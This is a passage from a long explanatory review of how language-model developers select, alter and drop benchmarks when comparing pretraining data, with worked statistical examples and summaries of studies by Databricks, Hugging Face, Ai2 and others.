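Mathematics and programming gained the most, because small models fail nearly all of these problems. In the lower rows, BoolQ's signal-to-noise ratio rose more than fortyfold, but its decisions remained poor. On CommonsenseQA the ratio rose and the decisions got slightly worse. SQuAD's prediction error more than tripled, and on Jeopardy, a trivia test, it rose from 3.5% to 18.6%. Part of the increase on SQuAD arises because the error is a percentage of the real value. The large model's score there is only about 0.15 bits per byte, so a small miss produces a large percentage error.

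Even the jump from 51% to 90% on Minerva MATH needs careful interpretation, because the new metric applies to the large models as well as the small ones. When Magnusson and colleagues changed the metric only for the small models and kept accuracy as the target, decisions on two mathematics benchmarks stayed close to guessing. The share of correct decisions exceeded 80% only when they also ranked the large models by the probability of the correct answer. So the small models can predict which corpus will make a larger model assign higher probabilities to reference solutions, but not yet which will make it solve more problems. At 1 billion parameters there may be little to predict, since much of the rank of a model that solves very few problems is luck. Magnusson and colleagues leave open whether changing the target is justified.

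In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) extended the idea of a continuous metric but kept the large models' accuracy as the target. They measured how well each small model predicted the next token in worked solutions by a much stronger model. Their best metric checks whether the actual token is among the small model's five most likely guesses and gives common tokens more weight. It ranked over 85% of the *DataDecide* pairs correctly with about a hundred-thousandth of the target compute. Doing as well with benchmark scores would take about 10,000 times more compute. However, they picked this metric from a library of 80, and no collection of trained models like *DataDecide* exists for testing such methods on hard reasoning benchmarks.

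### When the setup changes the winner

All these experiments hold the evaluation method or the training settings fixed while they compare corpora. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) vary the evaluation method in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*. They took six Norwegian models of 2 billion parameters that differed only in their training data, and scored them on the same classification tasks in two ways. Setup A used the cloze version of the tasks and measured accuracy. Setup B listed the answer options with letters and measured the probability of the correct letter. The setups also differed in how they adjusted for answer length and averaged scores across tasks.

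The two rankings were largely the reverse of each other. Only 3 of the 15 pairs were in the same order under both setups, giving a Kendall's τ (the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite order) of −0.6. The corpus MADLAD-400 came first under A and last under B, while two corpora of machine-translated English text moved from the bottom to the top. A laboratory that relied on these rankings would have bought or built quite different data depending on a few lines in its evaluation software.

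Qian and colleagues chose between setups by looking for scores that rise steadily during training, are clearly above chance, and rank models consistently from one checkpoint to the next. They tested 26 models on 80 tasks in four languages. The best setups for small models combined the cloze version from A with the length-adjusted answer probability from B. Answer probability was the better metric in 93% of comparisons that changed only the metric. Accuracy and lettered options became more competitive with three larger models, but that is too few models to settle the matter.

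One of the researchers' results shows how a setup can do well on such criteria without becoming more informative. When they took the best score over several prompts instead of the mean, models' scores were further from chance in 80% of comparisons. But they used the chance level for a single prompt, and the best of several scores is higher than the mean even when a model is only guessing.

Training settings can also change which dataset looks better. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a small model separately on a web corpus called DCLM and on a version with more of the repeated text removed. At one common learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, the original corpus gave the better model. At a slightly higher rate, the version with less repeated text gave the better model, both in predicting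 text and on the average of five benchmarks.

A simplified calculation for a single training step suggests why. If η is the learning rate, the change in a model's error on validation text is approximately:

Δ ≈ −η (g_val · g) + (η²/2) gᵀHg

The vectors g and g_val are the gradients of the error on the training and validation text. The first term is large when a step that reduces the error on one also reduces it on the other. The second term depends on H, which describes the curvature of the error, and grows with the square of the learning rate. At a tiny learning rate only the first term matters, but at ordinary rates the second can reverse the ranking of two corpora.

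Wang and colleagues recommend training small test models at learning rates 10 to 100 times lower than usual. They compared 23 data recipes and tuned the larger models separately for each one, as a laboratory would before an expensive run. The rank correlation between small and large models stayed below 0.75 at standard rates but exceeded 0.92 once the small models' rate was low enough. They criticise *DataDecide* for training all models of a given size with the same settings, whatever the corpus, because its "correct" choices may be correct only for those settings. Their own largest models have only about 1 billion parameters, so they did not test whether the result holds for a model the size of Olmo 3.

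Another weakness of decision accuracy is that it counts wrongly ranked pairs but ignores how much performance each mistake loses. Suppose small models rank 24 of the 25 corpora perfectly but put the worst one first. Only 24 of the 300 pairs are wrong, so decision accuracy is 92%, yet the laboratory trains its large model on the worst corpus. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026), an audit of the *DataDecide* results, found that decision accuracy did not guarantee a corpus within one point of the best at any of the 13 smaller model sizes. This result concerns the worst case, and typical losses may be much smaller, but a laboratory that makes a single choice should also consider how large the loss could be.

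### Reliability and validity

A test is reliable if it gives a similar ranking when repeated or used with a larger model, and valid if it measures the ability it is named for. Decision accuracy is evidence only of reliability, because it compares a benchmark's results with results from the same benchmark at a larger scale. Suppose a science test mostly rewards models for having read many exam papers. Corpora with more exam papers would score highest with both small and large models. The test would have strong signal, little noise and excellent decision accuracy, and a laboratory that relied on it would collect exam papers. Heineman and colleagues define a useful benchmark as one that detects true differences "in the ability that the benchmark aims to measure", but their signal-to-noise ratio cannot separate such differences from any other stable difference between corpora.

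Familiarity does seem to contribute to the spread. One metric in *DataDecide* adds up the probabilities a model gives to all the answers, right and wrong, so a model can raise it without knowing which answer is correct. At most small sizes, this total predicted the ranking of the large models as well as any other metric. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that it reflects how much text from the test's subject area a model has seen. Familiarity could affect scores even more in Setup B of the Norwegian study, because a model can raise the probability of the correct letter just by learning that some letter comes next. The tiny learning rates raise a similar concern. Wang and colleagues explain that training at these rates ranks corpora mainly by how closely the training text resembles the validation text, so the method depends on how well the validation text is chosen.

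Familiarity and ability can increase together. Models probably do learn more science from a corpus that contains more of it, and the total probability did predict the accuracy of larger models. The cloze version also doesn't require models to handle lettered options, so skill with that format cannot explain the *DataDecide* rankings, although familiarity with the wording of the questions still could.

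Heineman and colleagues offer one piece of evidence that the signal-to-noise ratio also tracks question quality. An earlier review of MMLU had found 20 subjects in which at least 5% of the questions contain errors. Ten of these were among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios. This overlap is consistent with their claim, since a wrong answer key penalises models that know the right answer. But if errors and ratios were unrelated, about seven of the faulty subjects would still be expected in the bottom 20, and ten or more would appear there about 8% of the time. The other ten faulty subjects were outside the bottom group, so a developer who filters by ratio still has to read the questions to find errors. Filtering MMLU down to 16 subjects also leaves the other 41 untested.

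The programming results in *DataDecide* are better evidence of validity because the paper used different measures for the small and large models. Probabilities from small models that could hardly program predicted which larger models would write more working programs, and running a program is a fairly direct test of programming. But both measures used the same short exercises. To find out whether the winning corpus produces a model that programs better, a laboratory would have to compare the large models on programming tasks that were not used to choose the corpus.

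## How developers select, alter and drop benchmarks in practice

A developer that wants to pick benchmarks by how well they rank models has a circular problem, because checking a ranking requires knowing which model is better, and the developer would normally use benchmarks to find that out. Several developers have published the procedures they used to get around this. They look for another sign that one model is better, such as the amount of training, and keep the benchmarks that agree with it.

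### Keeping benchmarks whose scores rise with training

The software company Databricks published an early example of benchmark selection in 2024. Its researchers tested which of the 39 public benchmarks in the Mosaic Evaluation Gauntlet, a suite covering six areas from reading comprehension to programming, could guide experiments. They trained five models of 3 billion parameters on increasing amounts of text, from 20 tokens per parameter to 500 (about 60 billion tokens to 1.5 trillion). Because earlier research had found that models improve predictably with more training, they assumed that the models trained on more text were better, and checked whether each benchmark ranked all five in that order.

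Databricks also varied the number of solved examples in the prompt, known as shots. Some benchmarks ranked the models correctly with any number of shots, and others only with certain numbers. StrategyQA, a set of questions that take several steps of reasoning, ranked the models correctly with no examples, but with one example its scores tended to fall as training increased. For benchmarks like this, Databricks chose as the default the number of shots at which scores most closely tracked the amount of training.

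The other benchmarks failed in one of two ways. On some, including MMLU, all five models did no better than guessing. On others, which Databricks called "poorly behaved", scores did not rise steadily with training, and a few got worse. Databricks suspected that these tests had too many questions with the same answer, repeated one question with small variations, or contained questions on which experts disagree. It removed them from the suite because of their scores, and recommended inspecting the questions. It kept the benchmarks where scores were no better than guessing, although they added noise to the average, because it wanted its models to improve at mathematics and the subjects in MMLU.

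A benchmark whose scores are unrelated to training has only a 1 in 120 chance of putting five models in the right order. But a useful benchmark can also fail this test. If it has a 90% chance of ordering each neighbouring pair correctly, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole order right only 66% of the time. Trying several numbers of shots gives both kinds of benchmark more chances to pass.

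A more basic weakness is that the method assumes every ability improves with training. If training on more web text made a model repeat popular misconceptions more often, its scores on a good truthfulness test would fall, and Databricks' rule would remove the test even though it had detected a real fault. Databricks acknowledged that if a benchmark measures an ability like this, "the decisions we made using this calibration method would be misguided". The five models were also trained on different amounts of the same kind of text, so the experiment gives only indirect evidence that a benchmark can distinguish a good dataset from a bad one.

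*Scaling FineWeb to 1000+ languages* (2024) describes how Hugging Face chose tests for comparing versions of a multilingual web corpus it was building. Hugging Face collected 185 tasks in nine languages: Chinese, French, Arabic, Russian, Thai, Hindi, Turkish, Swahili and Telugu. It then trained 49 models of 1.5 billion parameters, each on 30 billion tokens from existing web datasets, and scored them at regular intervals. The work took 73,000 processor-hours, partly because the researchers kept revising their implementations of the tasks and had to run them again.

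The researchers looked for four properties in each benchmark. Scores had to rise during training, with an average rank correlation of at least 0.5 between score and training step. The mean score had to be more than 20 times the noise, which they measured with four extra models per language that differed only in their seeds. Models had to do better than guessing. The ranking of the models also had to stay similar from one checkpoint to the next. For this last check, the researchers ignored the first 15 billion tokens of training, when the rankings were too noisy to use.

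FineTasks is a suite of 96 tasks, selected one by one from a larger set. The aim was to have at least one task per language in each of four categories: reading comprehension, general knowledge, language understanding and commonsense reasoning. The suite covers 35 of the 36 combinations of language and category. The exception is commonsense reasoning in Thai, where scores on every candidate task were too noisy and rose too unsteadily. A developer who uses FineTasks to compare two Thai datasets therefore cannot tell whether one of them improves commonsense reasoning more.

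XNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, met the criteria in six of seven languages but not in Chinese. The researchers tried four Chinese versions before they found a reliable one, the only one written by native speakers rather than machine-translated. This suggests that the criteria can detect badly made questions, although trying four versions also made it more likely that one would pass by luck.

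*FineWeb2* (2025), the paper on the finished corpus, lists 84 selected tasks out of 197. If it counts tasks the same way, at least 12 of the original 96 had been dropped by then. To see whether its recipe for cleaning web text worked beyond the nine languages, Hugging Face tested it on German, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese and Vietnamese, which it chose because they had enough reliable tasks. The corpus covers more than 1,000 languages, so for nearly all of them the recipe depends on results from languages with better tests.

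### A signal-to-noise ratio that favours easy tests

Hugging Face calls the mean score divided by the noise a signal-to-noise ratio, but it measures something different from the ratio of Heineman and colleagues, who use the spread between models as the signal. The two can give opposite results. In this invented example, a developer trains models on four datasets and gives each of them two quizzes:

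| Quiz | Scores on the four datasets, % | Noise, in points | Mean score ÷ noise | Largest gap ÷ noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80.0, 80.2, 80.3, 80.5 | 0.5 | about 160 | 1 |
| Hard | 5, 7, 8, 10 | 0.5 | 15 | 10 |

The easy quiz far exceeds Hugging Face's threshold of 20 even though it cannot distinguish the datasets, while the hard quiz falls below the threshold despite separating them clearly. Guessing can also produce a high ratio, as it did on MMLU with the ten models that Madaan and colleagues trained.

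Hugging Face's other criteria prevent some of these mistakes, since a task must also produce scores above chance and rank models consistently. Hugging Face also exempted tasks in which the model writes its own answer, because their ratios are usually low. A model that knows nothing scores zero on these tasks, instead of the 25% or 50% it would get by guessing on multiple-choice questions. This probably explains part of the difference in ratios.

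Fatimah, Corrêa and colleagues (*Raising Bars, Not Parameters*, 2026) also divided the mean score by its standard deviation to choose tests for LilMoo, a Hindi model with 0.6 billion parameters. They appear to have calculated both numbers across the checkpoints of a single training run, which treats improvement as noise. A score that climbs evenly from 25% to 45% has a mean of 35 and a standard deviation of about 6, giving a ratio of about 6, while a score that stays at 25% and fluctuates by half a point has a ratio of 50. They also checked whether scores rose with training, which works against this error, but a benchmark that does well on one measure will tend to do badly on the other.

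### Separate suites for small and large models

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues built OlmoBaseEval, a suite of 43 tasks, up from 11 in its predecessor. They first grouped the tasks by ability so that each ability would have one average score, because their researchers add training data to improve an ability such as programming, not the score on a particular programming test.

To form the groups, the researchers collected about 23,000 scores from 70 models by other developers, and assumed that two benchmarks measure similar things if they rank these models similarly. An algorithm repeatedly grouped the most similar benchmarks together, and the researchers decided by hand where to stop. They also moved a few tasks so that each group had a single format. This produced six groups: multiple-choice science tests, multiple-choice tests in other subjects, other question-answering tests, mathematics,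 programming, and filling gaps in programs.

Benchmarks can also rank models similarly because they share a format. In the Olmo data, tests with short written answers ranked models similarly to cloze tests, and both ranked them differently from tests with lettered options. The written-answer tests also often had incomplete lists of accepted answers, so correct answers could be marked wrong. The team therefore made lettered versions of five of them. A language model wrote the incorrect options, and researchers reviewed 200 sample questions from each test before producing the rest.

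The team next looked for tests that work at each model size. The largest models it trained from scratch for experiments had 1 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens, and the main suite was too hard to show whether they were improving. The team therefore built an easy suite for small models, which measures bits-per-byte on correct answers and gives a usable signal even at 190 million parameters. It kept the main suite for midtraining and the final pretraining run, after checking that models that did better on the easy suite generally did better on the main one.

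Measuring bits-per-byte requires a reference answer, and the benchmarks had none for most programming languages other than Python, so OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the missing programs. A small model does well on these tasks if it assigns high probability to o4-mini's programs. It probably needs to know the programming language to do that, but training data written in a similar style would also help.

Finally, the team measured noise using Heineman and colleagues' method. It compared how much scores fluctuated across the last 50 checkpoints of an earlier 13-billion-parameter model with how much they differed between ten outside models trained with similar amounts of compute. It removed BoolQ because scores on its yes-or-no questions were too unstable.

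Ettinger and colleagues repeated the analysis for midtraining, using checkpoints from five preliminary runs, and removed CruxEval from the programming average. CruxEval tests whether a model can predict a short program's output, or an input that would produce a given output. They describe this as a "relevant and unique capability", but the test would have added too much noise to the average. Engineers could still check the CruxEval score separately, but improving it no longer raised the programming average. The published list of tasks in the finished suite does not include CruxEval.

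Ettinger and colleagues also changed how they scored mathematics and programming. They used pass@k, a metric that counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. For many tasks, they let the model try 32 times and estimated its score for k = 16. *MaP* (2025), a paper on making scores steadier during training, supports this choice. In its experiments, scores on mathematics and programming tests followed training more consistently as k increased. Scores on multiple-choice tests followed it less consistently, because a model that guesses among four options has a 68% chance of being right at least once in four attempts. Ettinger and colleagues did not use pass@k for multiple-choice tests.

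The developers also chose 16 because their models would write 16 answers to each problem during reinforcement learning. They had observed that a base model's pass@16 score was roughly the most that this later training could achieve, so the metric helps them choose which base model to train further. They also measured the first attempt, which would matter more to a person who asks for a program once. To limit computing time, they required each task to finish within 30 minutes for a model with 7 billion parameters on a single processor.

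During midtraining, the team also adapted its chat tests for base models. It left out AlpacaEval and SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, because both require a paid model to judge the answers. When the chat tests and the main suite ranked models differently, the team attributed most of the differences to noise and relied primarily on the main suite.

The Olmo 3 team kept four benchmarks out of development and ran them only on the finished model: MMLU-Pro, BBH, DeepMind Math (school-style mathematics) and LBPP (Python problems). This prevents the team from choosing data that suits those questions. It gives less protection against data that suits a familiar kind of question, because MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, which the team consulted throughout. The overlap is greater for long documents. The team used the RULER benchmark during development and held out HELMET, but HELMET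 includes several RULER tests, as Ettinger and colleagues point out.

### Exceptions for well-known benchmarks

Developers sometimes keep a benchmark that fails their own criteria. For LilMoo, Fatimah and colleagues started with ten Hindi benchmarks and followed a single model as it trained on 376 billion tokens. They dropped TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), COPA (cause and effect), IITP-MR (opinions in film reviews) and IndicXNLI (a version of XNLI for Indian languages) because the scores were volatile, had a poor signal-to-noise ratio or little connection with training. On IITP-MR, scores tended to fall as training continued.

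Fatimah and colleagues dropped COPA and IndicXNLI but kept MMLU, and wrote that all six remaining benchmarks reliably track improvement. This is hard to reconcile with their results. They describe MMLU as the least stable of the six, and the two versions of LilMoo finished with 26% and 27% on it, where guessing gives 25%. MMLU scores never rose five points above chance, while scores on COPA and IndicXNLI both did so within the first 21 billion tokens.

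LilMoo's developers also selected the benchmarks by their own model's progress, then used them to compare LilMoo with other models. This can favour the developer, because its model will tend to improve on tests of whatever its training data teaches. Here the selection probably did not decide the result, because the first version of LilMoo was ahead of two similarly sized models from Alibaba's Qwen family across all ten benchmarks combined, although one of those models beat it on MMLU.

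*InfiX-V1* (2026), the technical report on a 209-billion-parameter model, describes its exceptions more openly. The developer, InfiX AI, chose a suite for comparing its finished base model with seven others, so comparability with published scores mattered more than it would in an ablation. It started with 44 candidate benchmarks and counted how many of 24 reports on other base models had used each one. It then measured how much each benchmark's results changed between late checkpoints, how well two halves of the same test agreed, and how often the difference between two models' scores exceeded the margin of error. It also checked which benchmarks ranked models in nearly the same way.

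InfiX AI generally kept the benchmarks that most other developers report, removed near-duplicates, and dropped tests that were both unpopular and of poor quality, which left 23 benchmarks. It replaced the original MMLU, HumanEval and MBPP with corrected or harder versions. It kept GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+ (a version of HumanEval with more thorough checks) and ARC-Challenge (the harder part of ARC) because other developers report them, although all four fell below its quality threshold.

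The report warns readers not to make much of small differences on these four benchmarks. One of its main results is that InfiX-V1's base model leads DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger Chinese model, by 2.5 points on the average of four programming benchmarks. But 78% of this lead comes from two of the benchmarks covered by the warning, LiveCodeBench and HumanEval+. On HumanEval+, the lead is four problems out of 164.

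InfiX AI also checked whether its selection was worth the trouble. It compared its suite with the most popular benchmarks and with 5,000 random selections from the same 44 candidates, always with the same number of benchmarks in each subject area:

| Measure | InfiX AI's suite | Random suites: mean (middle 90%) | Most popular benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of models separated, % | 74.6 | 71.8 (67.7–75.8) | 71.9 |
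| Agreement between halves of a test | 0.883 | 0.866 (0.842–0.891) | 0.867 |
| Overlap between benchmarks (lower is better) | 0.349 | 0.376 (0.337–0.417) | 0.409 |
| Spread of the models' averages, in points | 1.82 | 1.69 (1.42–1.95) | 1.56 |
| Agreement with the ranking from all candidates | 0.769 | 0.782 (0.615–0.923) | 0.667 |

InfiX AI's selected suite did better than the popular one on every measure. The popular suite contained several near-duplicates, so some abilities counted more than once. The gains over random selection were small, and all five results for InfiX AI's suite lie within the range that covers 90% of the random suites. The comparison seems to use the same measurements that guided the selection, so the advantage might shrink with new models. Since popularity was InfiX AI's main criterion, a developer that cared only about measurement quality could probably do better.

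### What developers dropped

Some researchers adopt someone else's complete suite. *Group-Level Data Selection for Efficient Pretraining* (2025), which proposes a method for choosing training text, evaluates its models on the 22 tasks of DCLM Core, a suite from DataComp-LM (DCLM), a public competition in selecting training data. The paper also follows the competition's standard training settings, which makes its results comparable with those of earlier methods. Using a shared suite stops researchers from choosing tests that favor their own method. But if the 22 tasks don't cover an ability, everyone who relies on them will miss it.

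The other developers made their own selections:

| Suite | Main criteria | Dropped or set aside | Stated reason | Kept despite poor results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauntlet (2024) | Correct order of five models by amount of training | The "poorly behaved" benchmarks | Scores did not rise steadily; some fell | MMLU and mathematics, with scores at chance |
| FineTasks (2024) | Rising scores, low noise, better than chance, stable rankings | 89 of 185 tasks, including all for Thai reasoning | Failed the criteria, or a better version existed | A Telugu task, to have one with written answers |
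| OlmoBaseEval (2025) | Spread between models compared with noise | BoolQ; CruxEval (from the average); AlpacaEval and SimpleQA (in midtraining) | Unstable yes-or-no answers; noise; cost | None named |
| LilMoo (2026) | Rising scores, low volatility, mean score compared with variation | TruthfulQA, COPA, IndicXNLI, IITP-MR | Little connection with training, volatility or a low ratio | MMLU, with scores near chance |
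| InfiX-V1 (2026) | Popularity, then measurement quality | 21 of 44, including MMLU, HumanEval and MBPP | Near-duplicates, or unpopular and of poor quality | GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, ARC-Challenge |

Hardly any of the reasons developers give concern how important the tested ability is. Importance mattered mainly when they made exceptions, as Databricks did for mathematics. As a result, an ability is more likely to stay in the suite if a large, stable test for it already exists, or if other developers report scores on the existing test.

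The same benchmark can also suit one developer and not another. Ai2 found CruxEval too noisy to include in its programming average, but InfiX AI gives it the same weight as its other benchmarks. Ai2 wanted to detect small changes between versions of one model during midtraining, while InfiX AI was comparing different developers' finished models, which scored from 71% to 90% on CruxEval.

### Decisions that leave no record

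Published procedures are good evidence of which rules a developer adopted and which benchmarks it removed, and they also show how much it still decided by judgement. Hugging Face sometimes found that one metric gave a steadier rise and another a better signal-to-noise ratio, and usually decided between them by checking which metric it had chosen for the same task in another language. Ettinger and colleagues chose the number of clusters by hand. Because of choices like these, another team could have followed the same written rules and ended up with a different suite.

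The documents rarely give the order of events. A researcher may notice that a promising dataset does badly on a benchmark, investigate the benchmark, and find that it is noisy. Another benchmark may be just as noisy, but if the dataset does well on it, nobody has a reason to investigate. Each removal would then be technically justified, but the suite would still come to favour the dataset. Nothing in these five accounts indicates that this happened, but a report written after the decisions would probably look the same either way. Ai2 released its checkpoints and evaluation software, so outsiders could check how noisy CruxEval is, but not what first made the team look at it.

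The accounts also come from developers that publish their models, datasets or methods, and a team with a careful procedure has more reason to describe it. None of the accounts covers practice at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Those companies face the same statistical problems, but they can afford more evaluation and commission private tests, so they may not need to drop the same benchmarks.

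## When the evaluation suite becomes the target of training

In the procedures described so far, engineers compare a few training runs and use the scores to choose between them. A developer can also have a program search a huge number of data mixes for the one with the best predicted average score. The tasks in the suite and their weights in the average then help determine what the model learns.

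### How Ai2 chose the data mix for Olmo 3

For Olmo 3, Ai2 had collected about nine trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text, from which it wanted a training mix of about six trillion. It sorted the web pages into 24 topics, such as politics, health and software development. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, set out the method for deciding how much to take from each category. A mix p is a list of shares, one per category, that add up to 1. The best mix is the one that minimises:

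Average loss = (1/n) Σ fᵢ(p)

Here n is the number of tasks in the suite, and fᵢ(p) is the bits-per-byte of a model trained on mix p, measured on task i.

Ai2 could not train a large model on every possible mix, so it used small models to estimate this average. It trained many models of 30 million parameters, each on 3 billion tokens of a different random mix. Ettinger and colleagues recommend about five times as many models as there are categories, or 120 for the 24 web topics. Together these take roughly a tenth of the compute of training one model of 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Ai2 then fitted a regression for each task to predict bits-per-byte from each category's share of the mix. Finally, a program searched for the mix with the lowest predicted average, without repeating any category more than about four to seven times.

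Results from small models are good predictors of larger models' average scores on the suite. Chen and colleagues trained small models and 1-billion-parameter models on the same mixes and ranked the mixes at each size. The two rankings had a correlation above 0.89 when the small models had at least 15 million parameters, but only 0.73 when they had 1 million.

The search greatly increased the shares of two web topics, "Science, Math, and Technology" and "Software Development". Ettinger and colleagues checked the result with 1-billion-parameter models. Compared with the natural proportions of the web, the new mix lowered bits-per-byte by 0.056 on average and by up to 0.209 on a single task. Results worsened on 13 of the 54 tasks, though by no more than 0.035 on any of them. The program allowed these losses because the gains elsewhere were larger.

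Ai2 had deliberately chosen benchmarks that cover science, medicine, mathematics and code, so a preference for technical text is to be expected. The result does not show whether such text also makes a model better at tasks outside the suite. Some of the weighting also comes from how tasks are counted rather than from a judgment of their importance. Chen and colleagues average over 52 tasks and count each subtask as a full task, so a programming test with versions in 17 languages has 17 times the influence of a test without subtasks.

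Ai2 also made three mixes, optimising one only for question answering, one only for mathematics and one only for code. Each was slightly better at its own target than the final Olmo 3 mix, which did much better than a mix in the natural proportions. Ettinger and colleagues rightly present this as evidence that the method works. It also means that the same pool of text and the same procedure produce different models when the evaluation suite changes.

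### The same measurements, two different models

A toy example makes the dependence exact. Suppose a laboratory can vary only the share of code in its training data, x, between 0 and 0.5. More code improves programming and leaves less room for history books:

Code loss = 1.0 − 0.4x

History loss = 0.8 + 0.3x

Two laboratories measure these lines. The first has a suite of three code tasks and one history task, so its average loss is 0.95 − 0.225x, which is lowest at x = 0.5. The second has one code task and three history tasks, so its average loss is 0.85 + 0.125x, which is lowest at x = 0.

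| Share of code | Code loss | History loss | Average with three code tasks | Average with three history tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.950 | 0.850 |
| 0.25 | 0.900 | 0.875 | 0.894 | 0.881 |
| 0.5 | 0.800 | 0.950 | 0.838 | 0.913 |

If both laboratories start with one-quarter code, each can truthfully report that its new model improved on its own suite, even though that model is worse than the old one on the other laboratory's suite.

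The best mix switches from half code to no code when history's weight in the average rises above 4/7, or about 57%. Suppose the second laboratory drops two history tests because they are noisy, which lowers history's weight from 75% to 50%. The best mix is now half code instead of none. The laboratory only meant to improve its measurements, but it gets a very different model. Real curves bend, so real mixes would shift less abruptly, and a developer can prevent this particular accident by fixing each subject's weight in advance.

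### Searching with one metric and checking another

A developer can find out whether an optimised mix is better in general by testing it on something the search did not use. In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) built this check into an automated search for training data. A language model wrote programs to select documents from ClimbMix, a web corpus that Nvidia had already filtered and rebalanced. Each program had to pick about 14 million of 553 million documents. The system trained a small model on a sample of the selection, returned the score to the language model, and asked for a better program. It repeated this up to 200 times per search.

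The researchers ran separate searches to optimize two metrics, bits-per-byte on a held-out part of ClimbMix and the average score on the 22 tasks of DCLM Core. For each search, they trained models of five sizes on the documents selected by the best program and measured both metrics. The table compares the results with those from randomly selected documents. Negative changes in bits-per-byte and positive changes in Core are improvements.

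| Parameters | Search on bits-per-byte: change in bits-per-byte | Search on bits-per-byte: change in Core, points | Search on Core: change in Core, points | Search on Core: change in bits-per-byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | −0.0009 | −0.04 | +1.01 | +0.0045 |
| 286 million | −0.0004 | +1.65 | +0.27 | −0.0003 |
| 537 million | −0.0004 | −0.94 | −0.44 | −0.0015 |
| 897 million | +0.0003 | +0.08 | +0.25 | −0.0012 |
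| 1.3 billion | +0.0010 | +0.38 | +1.18 | +0.0009 |

The program found with bits-per-byte raised Core by about 0.2 points on average, with gains at some sizes and losses at others. Meng and colleagues report that none of the Core gains was statistically significant, and that Core is probably too noisy to detect effects this small. The program found with Core made bits-per-byte worse at two of the five sizes, but at 537 and 897 million parameters it achieved better bits-per-byte than the program found with bits-per-byte.

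This is weak evidence about transfer, because bits-per-byte improved by only 0.1% even at the size used for the search. By 1.3 billion parameters, neither program did better than random selection on that metric. ClimbMix may leave little room for improvement. RegMix, a mixing method that influenced Olmo 3's, did worse than random selection on bits-per-byte at all five sizes. Random selection also has an advantage, since a random sample of ClimbMix resembles the part used for the test.

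### Keeping task data for midtraining

Data that imitates a benchmark can move scores far more than a change in the mix of web topics. Ettinger and colleagues write that task data, such as question-and-answer pairs, tends to have an "outsized impact on evaluation results" and can distort comparisons of other data sources. Ai2 kept such data out of pretraining for this reason and because there is too little of it to matter among trillions of tokens. It used the data in later stages, mainly midtraining, where synthetic mathematics and question-and-answer data made up about a third of the 100 billion tokens.

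Ai2 made some of this data directly from benchmark training sets. For each of the 7,500 problems in the MATH training set, it generated 100 similar ones, then added solutions in Python and conversations about the solutions. The collection, TinyMATH, has 1.14 billion tokens. In a short training run on equal parts TinyMATH and web text, the model's score rose 13.2 points on MATH and 13.9 on GSM8K.

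The equal gain on GSM8K suggests that the model learned more than the style of MATH problems. An older collection, whose makers had judged it by its effect on GSM8K, added 38.2 points on GSM8K but only 10.4 on MATH. Training data can also raise a benchmark score without being derived from that benchmark. CraneMath, which consists of rewritten mathematical web pages, added 18.5 points on MATH and 27.4 on GSM8K, although Ai2 had about five times as much CraneMath as TinyMATH.

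For reading comprehension, Ai2 had a language model write questions about Wikipedia passages. The model followed rules inspired by the instructions that makers of reading tests had given their human question writers. Compared with training only on web text, adding this data raised the average score on the written-answer tests by nearly two points. The improvement was concentrated in three reading tests, DROP, SQuAD and CoQA.

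Reserving task data for midtraining keeps it from distorting earlier comparisons between web sources. The finished model has still been trained on that data, so its scores aren't comparable with those of a model whose developer used less task data.

### How much of newer models' lead is preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much this practice affects comparisons between models. They collected 56 base models (models without post-training) with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They divided them at November 2023 because technical reports began around then to mention instruction data in pretraining and similar practices. They also count the many benchmark ablations that the developers of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 used to choose their data mixes, because these can select for test-like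 data even if nobody adds any deliberately.

To compare models trained with different amounts of compute, the researchers fitted this equation:

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

A is a model's accuracy, C its pretraining compute, r the accuracy from guessing, and ε random error. Below the threshold c, models do no better than guessing, and above it α is the rate of improvement. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute.

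Newer models led older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards the lead was 0.5 points on both benchmarks, which is not statistically significant. Some of the older models that caught up had previously scored no better than guessing.

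The researchers also recreated the gap using only the older models, by giving one copy of each the extra training. The trained copies scored 8.6 points higher than the unchanged models on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, close to the newer models' original lead. After both groups received further training of the same kind, the difference fell to 0.6 points.

A third experiment changed the test instead of the models. On the cloze versions of ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant lead. When the researchers presented the same questions with lettered options, as in MMLU, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC-Challenge and 11 on HellaSwag. On MMLU itself, switching to the cloze version removed the lead. Leaked questions would not explain this, because the questions were the same in both formats. The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions,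 but the results give little reason to think they knew more.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems probably teaches some mathematics as well as a format, so the result mainly shows that older models could gain the newer ones' advantage with little extra training. Comparing models at equal training compute also hides a practical improvement. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that Llama 3 8B closely matches Llama 2 70B, which took a similar amount of compute to train but costs much more to run.

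The effect on measured progress was still large. The researchers plotted the best accuracy available at each level of compute and measured the area between the curves for older and newer models. After the adjustment, this area shrank to about a sixth of its original size on MMLU and a fifth on GSM8K. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so these fractions may not hold for later progress.

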